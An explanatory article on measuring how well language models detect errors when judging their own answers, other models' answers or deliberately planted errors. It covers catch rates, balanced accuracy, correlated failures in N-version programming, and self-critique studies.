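# Whose errors a language model is asked to judge: its own, another model's, or planted ones

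## The three sources of errors and how a judge is scored

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions. Developers also use these models to check answers. A model may grade another model's test answers, filter out bad answers before users see them, supply feedback for training, or review and revise its own work. All of these uses depend on the model detecting mistakes. To measure how often it does, researchers give it answers they already know to be right or wrong and count its correct and incorrect verdicts.

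A researcher testing whether a model can find mistakes can collect wrong answers from that model or a different one, or make them on purpose. The model's measured ability changes with this choice, sometimes by a large amount, so a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the mistakes came from.

### One wrong sum

A model that writes "47 + 38 = 75" has probably forgotten to carry the 1, since the right answer is 85. The model that wrote the line is the generator, and the model that decides whether it is right is the judge (papers also say verifier, evaluator or discriminator). Some judges instead pick the better of two answers. A critic is a model that describes the error in words, for example "the tens digit should be 8". In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave their critics nearly the same task with six-digit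 numbers, asking them to name a wrong digit and give its correct value. One model can be the generator, judge and critic.

The line itself doesn't show where it came from. If the judge wrote it, it is an own error. If a different model wrote it, it is an other-model error. That model may be weaker than the judge, stronger or about equal. It may also belong to the same model family, in which case its mistakes may well resemble the judge's own. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or training methods. If somebody took the correct line and changed the 8 to a 7, that is a planted error, which papers also call synthetic, injected, inserted or tampered. Own errors and other-model errors are both natural errors, because they arose in attempts to answer correctly.

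"Own" and "other" describe the relation between an answer and its judge. If model A writes a wrong answer of 75, it is an own error when A judges it and an other-model error when B does. "Planted" describes how the error arose, and models often do the planting. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) had GPT-4.1 insert reasoning errors into worked solutions to math problems, then used a second model to confirm that each error carried through to a wrong final answer. People can also plant errors. Saunders and colleagues asked each of their human writers for one honest summary and one with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot.

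Planting errors is popular partly because the researcher already knows where they are, while natural errors take a lot of work to collect and mark. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) wanted natural errors for *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, so they had to design tasks hard enough that strong models of the time made mistakes, but clear enough that experts could agree on what was wrong. GPT-4 erred in about 62 percent of its responses and Llama 2 70B in about 80 percent. Annotators spent about 90 hours marking the 900 responses.

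### Three meanings of "own"

So far "own" has meant that the judge and the generator are the same model. Studies also use the word when the text is part of the model's current output, or when a label attributes the text to the model, regardless of who wrote it. An experiment can change one of these conditions while holding the others fixed.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, with the same prompt, in a fresh conversation, and with the generator's identity hidden, so any difference in how it judged its own errors had to come from the answers themselves. A plain comparison of own and other-model errors could still mislead, because one judge may accept nearly everything and one generator may make mistakes that fool every judge. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a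 statistical model that allows for both. It estimates the own-error effect, which is the extra chance that a judge accepts a wrong answer because it produced that answer itself.

Tsui varied whether an error appears in the user's turn or the model's turn of a chat transcript. A researcher with enough access can write any text into the model's turn and let the model continue from there. In his simplest illustration, the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 appears in one turn or the other with the same wording, and the model under test wrote neither version. One of his datasets consists of real mistakes by other models, which count as the tested model's "own" only because they are pasted into its turn. Tsui therefore limits his main claims to conversational role and does not extend them to authorship. His design also cannot separate the effect of role from the effect of where the text stands in the transcript,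 since the two change together.

The third kind of experiment changes only what the judge reads about the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models wrote no prose, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The same models then scored the sets under the label "your own selection" or "another language model", and each label was true in half of the conditions. The researchers had paired sets that a judge had rated almost equally without labels, so a shift in the scores could be attributed to the label.

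*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on blog posts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using no label, the true name and two false names. Chae and colleagues left names out because a model's reputation can affect the scores. A judge that gives higher scores to anything labelled "Claude" will seem to favour itself if the judge is Claude. Both studies measure quality scores, where the concern is self-preference (a judge rating its own output higher than the output's quality warrants), and neither measures how many wrong answers a judge lets through.

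A researcher can use the wrong sum to test authorship, position and attribution separately. She can show model A its own 75 in a new conversation without naming an author, paste model B's 75 into A's turn, or falsely tell A that B's 75 is A's work. When a user asks a chatbot to check what it has just written, the chatbot wrote the text, the text is in its own turn, and the user usually attributes the text to it as well. An experiment on only one of the three therefore does not settle how the chatbot will do in that case.

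### Catch rates and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, so the two add up to one. A separate figure covers the correct answers: the share of them that the judge accepts. The rest are false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

balanced accuracy = (catch rate + acceptance of correct answers) / 2

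Papers name these quantities differently depending on what they count as a "positive", so anyone comparing figures across papers needs to check this first. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a correct answer as positive, which makes the catch rate its true negative rate. Kamoi and colleagues count an error as positive, so their "recall" is the catch rate.

A catch rate means little on its own because a judge can raise it without getting better at telling right from wrong. A judge that rejects everything catches every error, but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as for a coin toss. Kamoi and colleagues found that listing "error" first among the possible verdicts raised judges' catch rate by an average of 16 percent with one wording of the prompt and 27 percent with another, even though the order gave them no new information about the answers. The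 effect varied widely between models and was very small for the strongest.

Judges also commonly make the opposite error, accepting work they should reject. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy obscures this weakness because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of 96 and 25 percent would be right about 91 percent of the time, while a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5 percent of the time. Their balanced accuracies would be 60.5 and 50 percent.

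Jain and colleagues' data also show why the two rates should be considered together. Of the 14 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5 percent, and the lowest acceptance of valid feedback, 83.8 percent. Its catch rate was more than twice that of most of the others, but its balanced accuracy is about 69 percent, a much smaller lead over the 60.5 percent of the typical judge above.

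Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* against the usual alternatives, which all shift with the mix of right and wrong answers in the test set. These are plain accuracy, precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right) and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In one of their examples, two judges look for rule-breaking responses, which make up 8.3 percent of a set. Judge A finds 76 percent of them and judge B finds 57 percent, yet B has the higher accuracy, 90 percent to A's 85, because it raises fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81 percent to B's 75.

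Their argument for preferring A rests on what happens when a judge compares two models. If x is the true share of correct answers, the share that the judge accepts is

accepted share = (acceptance of correct answers) · x + (false acceptance rate) · (1 − x)

The difference a judge measures between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. J is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus its false acceptance rate. It also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a judge with a balanced accuracy of 75 percent shows half of any real difference. This result is useful for comparing models, but someone screening medical answers may reasonably care more about missed errors than false alarms, and would want to see both rates rather than their average.

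### Gaps between answering, judging and criticising

Another group of measures compares how well a model checks answers with how well it writes them. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI named three of these measures. They start with the average quality of a single answer. The model then writes several answers to the same question, usually two, and the researchers measure the quality of the one that some form of checking selects.

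The generation-discrimination gap is how much accuracy improves over a single answer when the model itself picks from several answers. It depends on whose answers they are, because a judge can pick a right answer only if there is one. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of sums right. If its mistakes are random slips, two attempts will contain at least one right answer 91 percent of the time, and a perfect judge would gain 21 percentage points. If it fails on the same 30 percent of sums every time, a perfect judge would gain nothing.

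The generation-critique gap is the improvement from using critiques to choose between answers. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person or a program checks whether the critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the answer with the less serious fault is chosen. The gap depends on whether the answers contain faults that the model can name. Naming the fault may be harder in a misleading summary than in a sum with a dropped carry.

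The discrimination-critique gap is the amount by which selection by judgement beats selection by critique. Saunders and colleagues read a positive gap as a sign of faults that a model can detect but does not put into words. The gap also depends on the source of the answers, because a judge can use clues that do not help a critic. For instance, they suspected that a judge might recognise a human writer's style and guess that the writer's summaries tend to be flawed. Answers from another source may lack that clue, so the gap may shrink even though the model has not changed.

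### One judge, three results

The following numbers are invented. A judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers. It then judges 100 planted errors, 100 errors by a weaker model and 100 errors of its own.

| Source of the wrong answers | Correct answers accepted | Catch rate | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90% | 85% | 15% | 87.5% |
| Weaker model | 90% | 60% | 40% | 75% |
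| The judge itself | 90% | 35% | 65% | 62.5% |

Three papers, each using a different row, could describe this judge as dependable, middling or not much better than chance, all with correct arithmetic. Balanced accuracy does not solve this problem, because it corrects for how many wrong answers a test contains but not for what kind they are.

The choice of row also matters to anyone who uses the judge afterwards. Suppose the judge's makers measure its rates on planted errors and then use it to estimate how often the same model answers correctly. The true figure is 60 percent. The judge accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 65 percent of the wrong ones, which comes to 80 percent of all answers. To correct for the judge's leniency, the makers apply the formula above with the false acceptance rate they measured, 15 percent. They get 87 percent, which is further from the true figure than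 the uncorrected 80 percent.

Jain and colleagues propose a correction of this type. It assumes that a judge's rates stay much the same from one generator to the next, which they call a strong assumption. The correction worked well on their student programs, where the largest error was 1.2 percent, but probably in part because so little of the feedback was invalid that a wrong catch rate could have only a limited effect. Zhou and colleagues found a case where the assumption plainly fails. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

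## Why the source of an error should change the result

Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both cases, so the difference between 68 and 17 percent must come from the wrong solutions. A generator makes some kinds of mistakes more often than others, and a judge that tends to make the same kinds will probably have trouble detecting them.

### The plausibility argument

Saunders and colleagues ask whether a model should be able to find flaws in its own outputs reliably. If it understood a flaw, it could perhaps have avoided it in the first place. Suppose a model answers 75 for 47 + 38 because it habitually omits the carry. When a user asks it to check, it adds the columns the same way, gets 75 again and approves the answer.

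They reply that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. They compare this to a result in complexity theory, that every problem a computer can solve quickly (the class P) is also one whose solutions it can check quickly (the class NP). Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are slow to solve, though nobody has proved it. The comparison is loose because NP covers only problems with a quick mechanical test for a proposed solution. There is such a test for a completed sudoku, but not for whether a summary leaves out an important point.

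Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both answer and criticise, so they expected that any knowledge of a mistake available when it answers would also be available when it criticises. By the same reasoning, the critic has little to draw on that the generator lacked, apart from practice at criticising. Whether it finds a flaw in its own answer therefore depends on whether checking brings out knowledge that answering did not.

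### How often an error occurs and how often it passes

The argument can be made exact. Call a wrong answer w. The generator writes w with probability p(w), and the judge accepts w with probability a(w). When a model judges its own errors, its false acceptance rate is

acceptance of own errors = Σ p(w) · a(w) / Σ p(w)

where both sums run over all the wrong answers. This is an average of a(w) in which common errors count for more than rare ones. It is high when a rises with p, that is, when the wrong answers a model is most likely to write are also the ones it is most likely to accept.

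In an invented case, a model answers 47 + 38 wrongly 40 percent of the time and makes only three different mistakes. A second model is wrong just as often but tends to make different mistakes.

| Wrong answer | Chance that the judge writes it | Chance that the second model writes it | Chance that the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 86 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 715 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

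For the judge's own errors, the numerator is 0.27 + 0.04 + 0.004 = 0.314, and dividing by 0.40 gives an acceptance rate of 78.5 percent. If a researcher plants the three errors equally often, the judge accepts 53.3 percent of them, the plain average of the last column. It accepts only 36.3 percent of the second model's errors, because that model mostly writes 715, which is easy to reject.

The judge in this example accepts 75 nine times out of ten whoever wrote it, so the whole gap comes from how often each source produces each mistake, not from the judge recognising or favouring its own work. The gap is not yet an own-error effect. If the second model, acting as judge, also accepted 75 nine times out of ten and 715 twice out of ten, then 75 would simply be a convincing mistake whoever judges it, which is one possibility that Jin and colleagues' statistical model allows for.

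The argument also needs evidence that a rises with p, and *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some. A language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so its answer can change from one attempt to the next. Tan and colleagues asked models science and trivia questions, took each model's most probable answer to each question, and sampled 15 more. If the most probable answer was wrong, they called the error self-consistent when all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer, and inconsistent when the samples varied. A self-consistent error therefore has a very high p.

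They then tested several ways of detecting the errors. In one, the model reads its own answer and gives a probability that it is true. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing would give 50 percent. For Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, the figure was 67 percent when the errors were inconsistent and 53 percent when they were self-consistent. It was lower for self-consistent errors in all eight combinations of four models and two question sets, by 9 to 15 percentage points.

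This is roughly what the plausibility argument predicts, although the questions that produce self-consistent errors may also be harder to judge for other reasons. The measure also concerns ranking, so it doesn't directly give acceptance rates. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, inconsistent errors became much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. So even if a larger model makes fewer errors overall, a larger share of its errors can be hard for it to detect.

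### Where the argument fails

The plausibility argument doesn't cover errors that are accidents of sampling, because it assumes that an error is an answer the model rates as plausible. A model that gives the right digit a probability of 97 percent will still write a different one about three times in a hundred, and when it rereads the sum it may well recognize that the digit is unlikely. Suppose the wrong answers in the invented case, 40 percent of the total, were spread over 40 different slips, each with a probability of 1 percent and each accepted 20 percent of the time. The model would be wrong as often as before, but it would accept 20 percent of its errors instead of 78.5 percent. Slips in a long answer may be harder to catch, since the model continues from what it has already written and the later steps can make the slip look intended.

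A check can also use a different method from the one that produced the answer. To check the claim that 38 + 47 = 75, a judge can subtract 38 from 75. It gets 37 instead of 47, and so finds the missing carry without having to remember to carry. The difference is clearer in one of the artificial tasks that Saunders and colleagues used. The generator has to find true or false values for a set of variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds, which may take a lot of searching. The critic only has to name one clause that fails, and it can check the clauses one at a time. An easier method helps only if the judge uses it. If the judge solves the whole problem again in the same way, the plausibility argument applies again.

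Tools and new information weaken the link between p and a even more. If the judge runs a program and it crashes, the code's plausibility no longer matters. The same goes for a judge that looks up a date in a reliable source or receives the answer key. An experiment that gives the judge such help measures the model and the help together, so its catch rate doesn't measure the model's unaided ability to see its own errors.

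### Why different models fail on the same questions

The obvious remedy is to have another model do the judging. How well this works depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating, and the system runs all the programs on each input and follows the majority. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two programs fail together on only one input in a million.

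Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent work does not produce independent failures. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input, let t be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it. A difficult input has a high t. If somebody picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is t², exactly as independence requires. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the chance that both fail has to be averaged over the inputs:

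chance that both fail = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

E is the average over the inputs, and Var(t), the variance, measures how much t differs between them. E[t]² is the probability of a joint failure if failures were independent. Since a variance is never negative, joint failures are at least as common as under independence. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if t is the same for every input that occurs in practice.

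The same reasoning applies to models answering questions. Say that a model's chance of failing is 0.1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, so that it fails on 30 percent overall. The chance that two models both fail on a question is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, or 13 percent, compared with 9 percent if their failures were independent. So the second model fails on 43 percent of the questions that the first failed on (0.13 divided by 0.30). This is because a question the first model failed on is probably a hard one (five out of six failures fall on the hard half), not because the first failure causes the second.

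The effect can be far larger when most questions are easy. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five inputs, one of which makes up 99 percent of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003 percent. They actually both fail on 0.37 percent, about 110 times as many, so the second program fails in nearly two thirds of the cases where the first does.

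In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a version of the same program, which reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

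Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when the published figures imply about 126 if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed on each of two cases. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a common teacher or classroom could not explain the shared failures. Some mistakes were surprisingly similar. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs had to use.

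About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. They also suggested that compilers and tests may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so that misconceptions make up a larger share of the remaining faults. If so, natural errors that have survived an earlier check will be harder for the next judge than a fresh sample would be.

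Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and run programs. It used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of these never failed in the million cases that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

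Changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65 percent) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55 percent). Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Voting removes failures that only one program makes, but not those that two of the three share. The experiment covers a single specification, and none of the agents reviewed another's code, so it is only a reasonable guess that a model which writes the wrong circle would also approve it in someone else's program.

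A judge can get a problem wrong itself and still catch another model's error on it. Eckhardt and Lee count a joint failure whenever both programs are wrong, even if their outputs differ, but a judge that would itself have wrongly answered 86 may still reject a wrong answer of 75. For judging, it matters most whether two models give the same wrong answer, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate.

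By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Differences in method explain some of the gap between the two results. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so models sometimes agree by chance, and one wrong option may be closer to the truth and draw all the better models. Tan and colleagues used open questions and counted only errors that the second model also repeated in every sample, which is a demanding test. Models can fail on many of the same questions but give different wrong answers.

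### Using deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result is pessimistic because it draws both programs from the same population, with the same t for every input. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs written by deliberately different methods, such as different languages or testing procedures. Each method now has its own failure probability on each input, t_A and t_B, and the formula becomes

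chance that both fail = E[t_A] · E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If model A again fails on 10 percent of one half of the question set and 50 percent of the other, and model B has the reverse pattern, both models fail together on 5 percent of the questions, fewer than the 9 percent under independence. Model B therefore fails on only 17 percent of the questions that model A fails.

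Littlewood and Miller showed that such better-than-independent behaviour is possible in theory, but it is hard to find in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in the Knight and Leveson data and negative in data from an experiment with seeded errors (errors planted in programs), which they describe as rather contrived. They also warn that difference alone isn't enough, because if method B is much less reliable than method A, two A programs can be safer than one of each. A judge from another model family may likewise avoid the generator's usual mistakes but still catch fewer errors overall because it is weaker.

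The acceptance rate for any source of errors equals the plain average of a(w), plus the covariance of p and a divided by the average p. In the earlier invented case, the plain average is 53.3 percent. The covariance term adds about 25 percentage points for the judge's own errors and subtracts about 17 for the second model's. For errors planted equally often, the term is zero because p doesn't vary. A model from the same family would probably fall between the first two. In real judges, the measured difference between acceptance rates for own and other-model errors varies.

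### Planted errors can be too easy or too hard

Planting each error equally often might be a fair compromise if researchers had a list of the mistakes a generator would make, but they rarely do. Instead, they or their programs invent mistakes, most of which a generator might never have written. Critics of planted errors make two opposing complaints.

One complaint about planted errors is that they are too easy to catch, because an edit leaves inconsistencies behind. Suppose the correct working for the sum reads "7 + 8 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8; the answer is 85". If somebody changes only the final answer to 75, a judge can catch the error without checking any arithmetic, because the answer contradicts the step before it. A model that really forgot the carry would have written "4 + 3 = 7", and its answer would agree with its working. Tsui checked that each planted error carried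 through to the final answer, which guards against the crudest version of this problem, but an edited solution may still differ from a natural one in style or in the kind of mistake it contains.

Software testing offers some evidence for this complaint, because researchers have long planted faults in programs to measure how well tests find them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) rejected the faults supplied with a standard collection of programs as too trivial, since tests detected 60 percent of them on average. It replaced them with other artificial faults, chosen more carefully. Planted faults also tend to be simpler than real ones, and the usual planted fault is a single edit. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites one study in which more than 70 percent of real faults involved more than two places in the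 code, and another in which more than 50 percent did.

The opposite complaint is that planted errors are too hard to find, because whoever plants them is trying to hide them from the reader. Saunders and colleagues asked writers for deliberately flawed summaries, and readers working without help from a model found the intended flaw only 27 percent of the time. There is no exactly comparable figure for natural errors, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an honest summary. But someone trying to deceive will probably introduce different flaws from someone who is careless. The same concern applies to the bugs that people inserted in code to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic.

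Selection makes a set of planted errors harder still. A researcher may test each error on a judge and keep only those it accepts, to remove trivial ones. With equal numbers of the three errors in the invented case, the judge accepts 53.3 percent. When shown the accepted errors again in a new conversation, it accepts 68.8 percent of them, because most are 75s. The judge is no worse than before, but the test now contains a larger share of the errors it tends to miss. A different judge with other weaknesses might find the same set quite easy.

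Software testing also provides evidence for this side. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises earlier research which found that faults planted by hand can make a set of tests look worse at finding faults than it really is. Carefully selected mutants, which are copies of a program with a small automatic change, gave a good indication of how well the tests found real faults. But mutants can still behave differently from real faults. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) examined cases in which a fault corrupts a program's internal data but the corruption disappears before it reaches the output, so a test doesn't detect it. This was surprisingly rare among 386 real faults when the researchers tested individual pieces of code, but it was common with mutants.

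So a planted set can err in either direction, depending on how it was made. The consequences are clearest in error seeding, an old method for estimating how many faults remain in a program. Suppose a team plants 100 faults, and testers find 80 of them along with 40 of the program's own. If the testers also found 80 percent of the program's own faults, it had 50 and 10 are left. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that this estimate assumes planted faults are as hard to detect as the program's own. If the testers found only 40 percent of the program's own faults, it had 100 and 60 are left.

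Planted errors may be useful for ranking judges even when the measured rates are wrong, just as mutants can indicate which tests are better at finding real faults. This works only if the errors that separate good judges from bad ones are similar in the planted and natural sets. It is least likely to work for a judge's own errors, because a planted set shared by all the judges may not include the mistakes that each judge would make itself and be most likely to accept.

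## What happens when models criticise their own answers

Researchers can test how a model judges its own mistakes by having it answer questions and then check its answers. Saunders and colleagues did this in 2022, when it was not yet clear that language models could write useful criticism. They trained their models for the task, and the models did fairly well. Over the next two years, other groups tried similar experiments with ordinary chatbots and got much worse results. Newer studies of models that write out long reasoning before they answer have had mixed results.

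### One model trained to answer and criticise

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly with summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 of these summaries, and a model learned from them to write its own. The contractors then criticised the model's summaries, and a new model learned from the combined data to write summaries and to criticise them. In one example, the summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game. The model also learned to estimate whether an answer had any flaw and whether a critique was helpful, and to rewrite an answer.

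The researchers trained five models of increasing capability in this way. The share of answers in which contractors found nothing to criticise rose from under 15 percent for the weakest model to over 30 percent for the strongest. The flaws that remained in the stronger models' answers were also harder for a critic to name. The researchers paired every model as critic with every model as generator, and counted how often the critique was helpful when a contractor had also found a flaw. Larger critics wrote helpful critiques more often for any given generator, but any given critic wrote them less often for the answers of larger generators. When each model criticised its own answers, helpful critiques still became more common with size, because the critics improved faster than the answers became harder to criticise.

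This is encouraging for self-checking, but the models had to write a critique even if the answer was perfect. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can name a flaw when it has to assume there is one, not how often it would detect one without that assumption. The training data also contained more critiques of larger models' answers, which may have given the larger critics an advantage, although Saunders and colleagues thought the effect was minimal. The trend was less clear on their artificial tasks, such as addition, and they saw no strong reason to think it was a general rule.

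### What readers found with the critic's help

The researchers also tested whether the critiques helped people. Contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight critiques from the strongest model. That model had written some of the summaries, and the human writers had written the rest, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws. Contractors with critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, and they found more in all three kinds of summary.

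Contractors found the intended flaw in the misleading summaries 27 percent of the time unaided and 45 percent of the time with the critiques. In the model's summaries, they found at least one flaw in 54 percent of cases unaided and in 78 percent with the critiques.

The first pair of figures measures how often contractors found one known flaw. Each writer of a misleading summary recorded the flaw and later checked whether the contractors' criticisms covered it. A contractor who pointed out other faults but missed the intended one failed. The second pair counts any criticism, even a trivial or mistaken one, and nobody knew how many of the model's summaries really had flaws. The rise from 54 to 78 percent could therefore mean that contractors found more real flaws or that they accepted doubtful critiques.

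Saunders and colleagues used the misleading summaries partly to deal with this uncertainty. The people who wrote those summaries judged 73 percent of the unaided criticisms valid and 71 percent of the aided ones, so the model's critiques did not make contractors much less careful. But the figures are not evidence that readers find a model's natural errors twice as easily as deliberate ones. Only the second pair involves self-criticism, because there the critic had also written the summary.

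### Choosing between its own answers

Saunders and colleagues used pairs of each model's own answers to measure the gaps between answering, judging and criticising. Choosing between the two answers, whether by judgement or by critique, gave better results than taking a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. Judgement worked better than critique for summaries and for the logical formulas. Critique worked better for addition, for putting words in alphabetical order, and for RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions where the critic names a wrongly answered question and gives the right answer.

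A model could choose better by naming a flaw than by judging whether there was one, probably because the critiques received outside help. A program that had the right answers checked whether each critique was valid, so the model could try critiques it had little confidence in without being penalised for wrong ones. If the model guessed that the third digit of a sum should be 4 and the program confirmed it, the sum was certainly wrong. The judge had no such program to check its verdicts.

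An appendix to the paper describes a fairer comparison, in which the model's own estimate of whether a critique is helpful replaces the outside check. Saunders and colleagues suspected that judgement would then do better on the artificial tasks too, but they did not test this. On summaries, where people had checked the critiques, using the model's estimate instead seemed to work about as well, though the results were noisy. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved their choices, but judgement still did better. Its advantage on summaries was about the same for models of every size, which suggests that even the larger models could detect flaws they did not put into words.

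Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, ran a similar experiment with 14 models that had no special training as judges. Each model wrote several answers to questions in mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, then picked the best. The model's choice was significantly better than a random pick from the same answers in only 2 of 56 comparisons, both on trivia, with gains of 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points. On trivia, Llama 2 7B's choices scored 20.2 percent, compared with 37.1 percent for a random pick.

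Training probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of human verdicts, while Jiang and colleagues gave theirs two or three examples in the prompt. The later study also had limited room for improvement, because the researchers set the models to produce only highly probable answers, which are more likely to be all correct or all wrong. GPT-4-turbo got 93.6 percent of the mathematics right when one of its answers was picked at random, so even a perfect judge could have gained at most 6.4 points.

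Jiang and colleagues then replaced the wrong answers with ones that were easier to spot. On trivia they used correct answers to other questions, and in mathematics they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. The models' choices improved on both, and on trivia they beat the random pick by a large margin, so the models could do the task when the errors were obvious. But the replacements were so crude that the experiment can't separate the effect of an error being the model's own from the effect of it being plausible.

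### Recognising a false claim in a new conversation

A model can do much better when it has to check only one claim from its answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT answered 39.9 percent correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6 percent. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before giving a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the false factorisation 13 × 745.

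The researchers asked the same model about the false claim from each explanation in a new conversation, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its false claims, and GPT-4 87 percent. The plausibility argument fails for these errors because the check is easier than the original question. The model had answered before doing any work, and the false claim followed from that answer. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to 10 percent or less on the prime number questions and 30 percent or less on the flight questions.

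These percentages are probably higher than a catch rate for whole answers would be, because the researchers located the false claim and the model did not have to search for it. The figures also cover only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" to any checking question would have scored well too.

### Reviewing and revising an answer

People usually want a corrected answer, not only a verdict. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. They gave the models no outside feedback, a condition they call intrinsic self-correction. The accuracies below are for school mathematics problems.

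| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

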